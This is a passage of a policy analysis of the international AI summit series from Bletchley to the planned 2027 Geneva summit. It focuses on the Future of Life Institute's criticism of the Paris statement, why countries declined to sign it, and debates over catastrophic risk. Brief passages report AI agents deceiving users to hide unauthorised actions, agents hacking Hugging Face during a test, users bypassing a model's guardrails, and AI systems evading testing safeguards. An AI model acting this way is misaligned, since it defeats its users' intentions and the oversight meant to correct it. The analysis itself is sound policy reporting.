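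### What the statement leaves out

Taken literally, the charge that the statement ignores Bletchley and Seoul is false, because the signatories name and praise both summits. But they treat the two meetings as past achievements and assign nobody to continue their work. They only "note" the companies' commitments, without asking whether the companies had kept them, although the deadline was the Paris summit.

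The statement contains nothing on risk thresholds, loss of control, or biological and chemical weapons. It also does not mention the AI safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, complained to Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems. The signatories did reaffirm their commitment to an international scientific panel on AI under the United Nations, but that panel did not exist yet.

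The Paris statement also included one risk missing from the previous summit's 2024 declaration, the threat to information integrity. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, pointed out the earlier omission and welcomed the change, but warned that no concrete measures came with it.

Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique told Davies that when so many countries draft a text together, they often end up with the smallest common denominator. This explains the statement's vague wording better than its choice of subjects. The same countries accepted whole paragraphs on energy and employment, and at Bletchley even China and the United States had agreed on a description of catastrophic risk. France could have proposed repeating that description, but the January draft suggests that it did not.

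Others also found the text weak. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, was more concerned with existing harms and thought the statement did not adequately address those either. Galissaire said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, however, praised the energy observatory as an "important step forward".

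Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", a remark that the press often reported alongside Tegmark's. Both men thought governments were moving too slowly, but their aims differed. Amodei wanted the next summit to address the risks of AI, the economic transition and "the need for democracies to keep the lead". FLI could hardly have endorsed the last of these, because its approach to China assumes that no country can safely win a race for the lead in AI.

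### Whether a weak text is worse than none

CSIS reports FLI's appeal not to sign but does not give FLI's reasons. One argument for refusing is that a signed statement becomes the starting point for the next summit and lets a government say it has acted on AI when it has only agreed to general aims. If enough governments refuse, the hosts also have a reason to offer something better.

Some organisations criticised Britain for not signing the statement. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI, according to the charity's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's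 *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

The two men argued that a country with influence over AI safety loses some of that influence by leaving a joint effort, and that the text contained little a government could object to. Neither argued that the text was strong. Dudfield wanted "bolder government action" on misinformation, which is close to the one risk the statement names.

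FLI's advice also had a practical weakness, because a refusal to sign does not show the reason for it. UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's decision not to sign because it hoped for more energy for the industry and close work with American partners. A refusal that pleases those who want less attention to the environment puts little pressure on the hosts to add more about catastrophic risk. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by contrast, presents the same decision as a possible sign that Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. To send that message clearly, the British government would have had to publish the wording it wanted.

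The appeal also fits poorly with FLI's other aims. FLI wanted China to take part in the summits, and China signed in Paris. If the Western governments had followed FLI's advice, the statement would have had China's signature but not theirs, and it is not obvious that a better text would have followed. They were also partly committed already, because the EU's member states had endorsed the wording before the summit opened. FLI was right that the statement was not worth much, but the case that it did harm is weaker.

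### Whether weakness caused the refusals

Tegmark's explanation at least partly fits Britain's official reason for declining to sign. Britain wanted more clarity on governance and more on national security, which meant a text with more substance. But national security is not the same as catastrophic risk, and Britain never said publicly that it wanted thresholds or a passage on loss of control.

Many observers suspected that Britain had simply followed the United States. The Times judged that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". Before the summit, Bradley had advised that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. On the Monday, after the American objections became public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US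 refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

The government denied that it was following the US. A spokesperson told the BBC, "This isn't about the US", and another minister, Alex Norris, repeated the denial the next morning in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best for British* (2025). The prime minister's office said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner carried as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. That is hard to believe a day after Kyle's remarks, when the American objections were already in the news.

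However, Britain joined the coalition on sustainable AI, publicly supporting what the Americans reportedly wanted to delete, so it probably did not share their objections to the text. It may still have wanted to avoid leaving the United States isolated. The public evidence fits either motive, or a mixture of the two.

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries involved in the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey took part at Bletchley but are not on the Paris list, though their absence alone does not show why they did not sign.

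Tegmark's explanation does not hold for the United States. In every published account of the negotiations, the Americans objected to things the statement contains, such as multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, and in none did they ask for more on safety. A text closer to FLI's wishes might have persuaded the British to sign, but it would have given the United States another reason to refuse if the report about existential risk is correct.

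## The dispute over what AI summits are for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the French hosts wanted different things from the Paris summit, and they still disagree about what AI summits are for. They dispute whether catastrophic risk should lead the agenda, how many countries should take part, and whether a summit is the right place to deal with such risks.

### Should catastrophic risk lead the agenda?

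Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, saw no evidence that AI systems could escape human control and had dismissed the idea as "science fiction". Banners in the main hall carried the slogan "AI Science, not Science Fiction", as Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet noted in a commentary for RUSI. Bouverot also wanted time to discuss the benefits of AI. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she said, according to The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*.

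An unsigned commentary on eTrade for all, a website on digital trade and development, makes a fuller case for the change. It argues that the Paris summit moved governments' attention from speculative long-term risks to jobs, market concentration and the role of the United Nations. These priorities are reasonable for most countries, because a government with no large AI company of its own can do something about employment or energy use but very little about how an American laboratory tests its next model.

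*AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) goes further and describes the summit as a welcome chance to marginalise existential risk for good. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that policymakers were embarrassed by the fear of human extinction but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the vague term "AI safety", which covered both that fear and more ordinary dangers. In his view, the fear distracted people from the dangers he considers real, which include chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, cyberattacks, disinformation and bias. He wants government institutes to keep testing models for these dangers.

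Weapons and cyberattacks, which MacCarthy takes seriously, are also among FLI's five red lines. He and FLI disagree mainly about loss of control, which he calls far-fetched, and much less about whether governments should test powerful models. His praise for the summit is therefore rather odd, because the hosts left weapons and cyberattacks out of the Paris statement along with loss of control.

The organisers of the Paris summit moved loss of control to the side events, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in his RUSI commentary, found discussion of present harms "notably muted" as well. If speculative risks drew attention away from real ones, that discussion should have grown. One summit is weak evidence, but it suggests that something other than speculative risks was displacing discussion of present harms.

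Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, thought the summit served industry. They attended as delegates and supported the French plan for public-interest AI, but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". On jobs, they heard mostly about retraining, when they wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all. On climate, they heard more about AI as a tool for sustainability than about the environmental strain it causes. They blamed the "false urgency" of an AI arms race for this. FLI also blames a race, but its concern is where the race will lead, while AI Now's is who profits in the meantime.

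Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, welcomed the move away from "AI safety" but called the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies had failed to agree on how to regulate AI. They also took up Vance's point that safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. Wildeford replied in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. This effect also depends on how the rules are designed, since a duty that applies only to the most advanced models, as in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, falls mainly on the companies already in the lead.

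Events in 2026 made the "science fiction" charge much harder to defend. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts how AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test that summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites METR for at least 44 documented cases in which AI agents acted against their user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent used deception to hide what it had done.

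Aguirre concludes that the companies "have already lost control of their products". That stretches the term "loss of control", which the International AI Safety Report reserves for cases where people have no clear path to regaining control. Aguirre does not describe a system that nobody could stop. The 44 cases also can't be turned into a rate, because there is no count of the tasks that agents completed as intended. But they show agents doing, without permission, some of the things that a real loss of control would require, which is enough to put the subject on a summit's agenda. FLI's argument that it should come first still depends more on how bad the worst outcome could be than on anything that has happened so far.

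### Many countries or few?

As the summits have grown, their texts have contained less about catastrophic risk. The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026.

| Text | Countries | US | UK | China | Describes severe or catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
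| Paris statement, 2025 | 57 on the day | No | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether a summit produces a serious text probably depends more on the host than on the number of countries attending. The French had drafted a statement without catastrophic risk before they knew how many countries would sign it, and the group at Bletchley already included the United States and China. Each host picks the name and the themes, and none since Britain has put "safety" in the title. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

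The case for a small group is that few countries build the technology. The United States and China control about 90% of advanced models, according to FLI's fact sheet for the UN, and five American companies own over 70% of the computing power used for AI. An agreement among a few governments could therefore cover nearly all of the most dangerous development. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that rules for only the most advanced models are easier for the US government to accept because they do not burden the rest of the economy.

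FLI's answer was its two-track structure, which would separate the governance of general-purpose AI from wider public-interest uses. Campos and Touzet credit the idea to an Oxford report, probably *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which FLI's Imane Bello co-wrote. In their version, the second track would involve "a larger set of stakeholders", which implies a smaller group in the first. Separate tracks would give each subject its own time and experts, and a dispute about energy or inclusion could no longer hold up a text on biological weapons.

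This would harm the countries left out of the first track. They would be just as exposed to a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and would have to use models under rules they had no part in writing. They already depend on decisions made elsewhere. According to the same fact sheet, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to a model after several companies reported bypassing its guardrails, and Anthropic had to take the model offline. The order may well have been sensible, but foreign users had no say in it. Four months earlier in New Delhi, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, had warned against leaving the "turn-on and turn-off button" to outside suppliers.

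Separate tracks also make bargains harder. Before Paris, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, suggested tying AI benefit-sharing schemes to safety commitments from recipient countries. Governments would struggle to make such a deal if they discussed benefits in one meeting and safety in another. A two-track summit would probably produce a stronger text on catastrophic risk, but for that text to be accepted more widely, the first track would need at least some members that do not build advanced models.

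### Is a summit the right forum?

Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that two tracks would be enough. He thought it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back towards the goals of Bletchley, or to combine extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth, because the result would be watered down for everyone. He wanted a separate process for safety and security, close to technical and security experts. Campos and Touzet considered a new forum as a fallback if the two tracks failed. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed the civilian use of nuclear energy. The conference helped create a lasting forum on nuclear governance.

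Wildeford, who analyses and forecasts AI developments, defended AI summits in general, but not the one in Paris. He argued that governments have to meet and press companies together, because companies cannot decide by themselves what a good outcome looks like and no single government wants to act alone. He credited the series with some success, since Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI made new safety commitments around the time of the Paris summit. Mistral AI, the host country's leading developer, had promised in Seoul to produce a framework but had not done so, and he saw little sign that anyone cared. Summit deadlines can evidently get companies to act even when the next host takes little interest, but someone still has to follow up with the companies that miss them.

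#### Singapore, April 2025

According to Davies, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Singapore's government held a conference on AI safety research in April 2025, before the next summit. Representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, as did participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The participants published a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus, in three areas: assessing AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and controlling them after release. The third area covers monitoring, ways to switch systems off, and plans for responding to incidents.

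Max Tegmark, who contributed to the report, said Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He was right about the experts, but agreeing on what to study is much easier than agreeing on what to require of companies. The report listed risk thresholds among the topics that still needed research, although governments had hoped to have proposals on them by February. The conference usefully kept Chinese and American specialists working on the same problems, but it could not replace a decision by their governments.

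#### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit produced the most widely endorsed text of the series, and the weakest on safety. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations. Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which had endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Paris one, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the United States and Britain.

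The governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the basis for trust and welcome a shared library of technical tools, the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", while "voluntary" appears ten times. It also does not name Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. It contains no cautionary passage on dangers such as new pathogens, although the news agency report in Dawn describes its tone on them as cautious.

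Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The summit's declaration was published the next day with the United States' endorsement. Amba Kak of AI Now saw that endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The New Delhi declaration also counts against Tegmark's claim that countries didn't sign the Paris text because it was weak, since the countries that refused in Paris accepted a weaker text a year later.

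AI companies voluntarily committed in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models better in underrepresented languages. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, was less satisfied. He said that people "in the corridors" had talked more urgently than before about dangers ranging from child safety to loss of control, but that these did not reach the official outcome. His criticism was much milder than Tegmark's "belly-flop" remark, although FLI had more reason to complain about the New Delhi text.

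FLI had also asked for less. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), published the day before the summit opened, contains no red lines and no proposal for two tracks. FLI now wanted safety researchers and people who use AI for development to work together instead of "at cross purposes". It asked for a closed-door briefing on misuse for senior officials instead of the live demonstration it had requested in Paris. It still listed loss of control and weapons as "extreme risks", for which governments should demand safety guarantees from developers.

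The main new request is that every country build the capacity to audit and test the AI systems used within its borders, wherever the developer is based. FLI presented this as a matter of strategic autonomy, which suited an Indian audience. The request also partly answers the objection to a small first track, because a country that can test a model need not rely on the judgement of the country that built it. FLI also suggested that emerging economies use their combined market power to demand testing before release. Most of them would struggle to do the testing themselves soon, because it requires scarce specialists and access that companies may refuse.

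FLI expected the summit to announce a publicly funded international research centre (a "CERN for AI") and a network for safety testing in developing countries. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list, includes neither.

#### The United Nations and the autumn of 2026

The UN now has the scientific panel that governments in Paris promised to support. It has 40 independent members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or through human misuse, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an overview by the UN information centre UNRIC.

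Delegations from 163 countries discussed the panel's preliminary report in Geneva in July, at the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. No summit has had such a broad membership, and no host can rename the Dialogue or drop the panel's findings. But the Dialogue exists to exchange practices and encourage common approaches, and it cannot impose rules. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

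Some governments are no longer waiting for everyone to agree. On 21 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council, so summits are no longer the only place where company leaders answer to many governments at once.

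Aguirre called the week's speeches welcome but insufficient. He wanted every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities and bar companies that don't comply from its market. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, singled out recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. This brings back one of the red lines that FLI had left out in New Delhi, but with a different enforcement method. In Paris, FLI wanted governments to agree on limits together. Now it wants each government to legislate immediately and use access to its market as leverage. A country can do this without a summit. The threat is credible from the EU or India, but a small country that excluded a leading developer might mostly hurt its own users.

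Safety has even returned as the subject of a declaration with Paris in its title. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits its signatories to advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

#### The next summit

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the second UN Dialogue in New York. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, which are to seize the opportunities of AI and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Most of FLI's concerns extend beyond how people use models to how companies develop and test them, but the organisers say the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments. Fabiola Gianotti,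 a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the government's delegate for the summit.

In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promises that the Geneva summit will build on all four earlier summits and bring the many existing forums together. Switzerland also wants to stress the participation of developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). But Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, warns in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the meeting must not end with just a nice group photo.

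At both the Paris and New Delhi summits, FLI asked for more frequent meetings, but governments have spaced them further apart. The gaps between the first four summits were about six, nine and twelve months, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. In its fact sheet for the UN, FLI reported that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow sixteenfold between New Delhi and Geneva.
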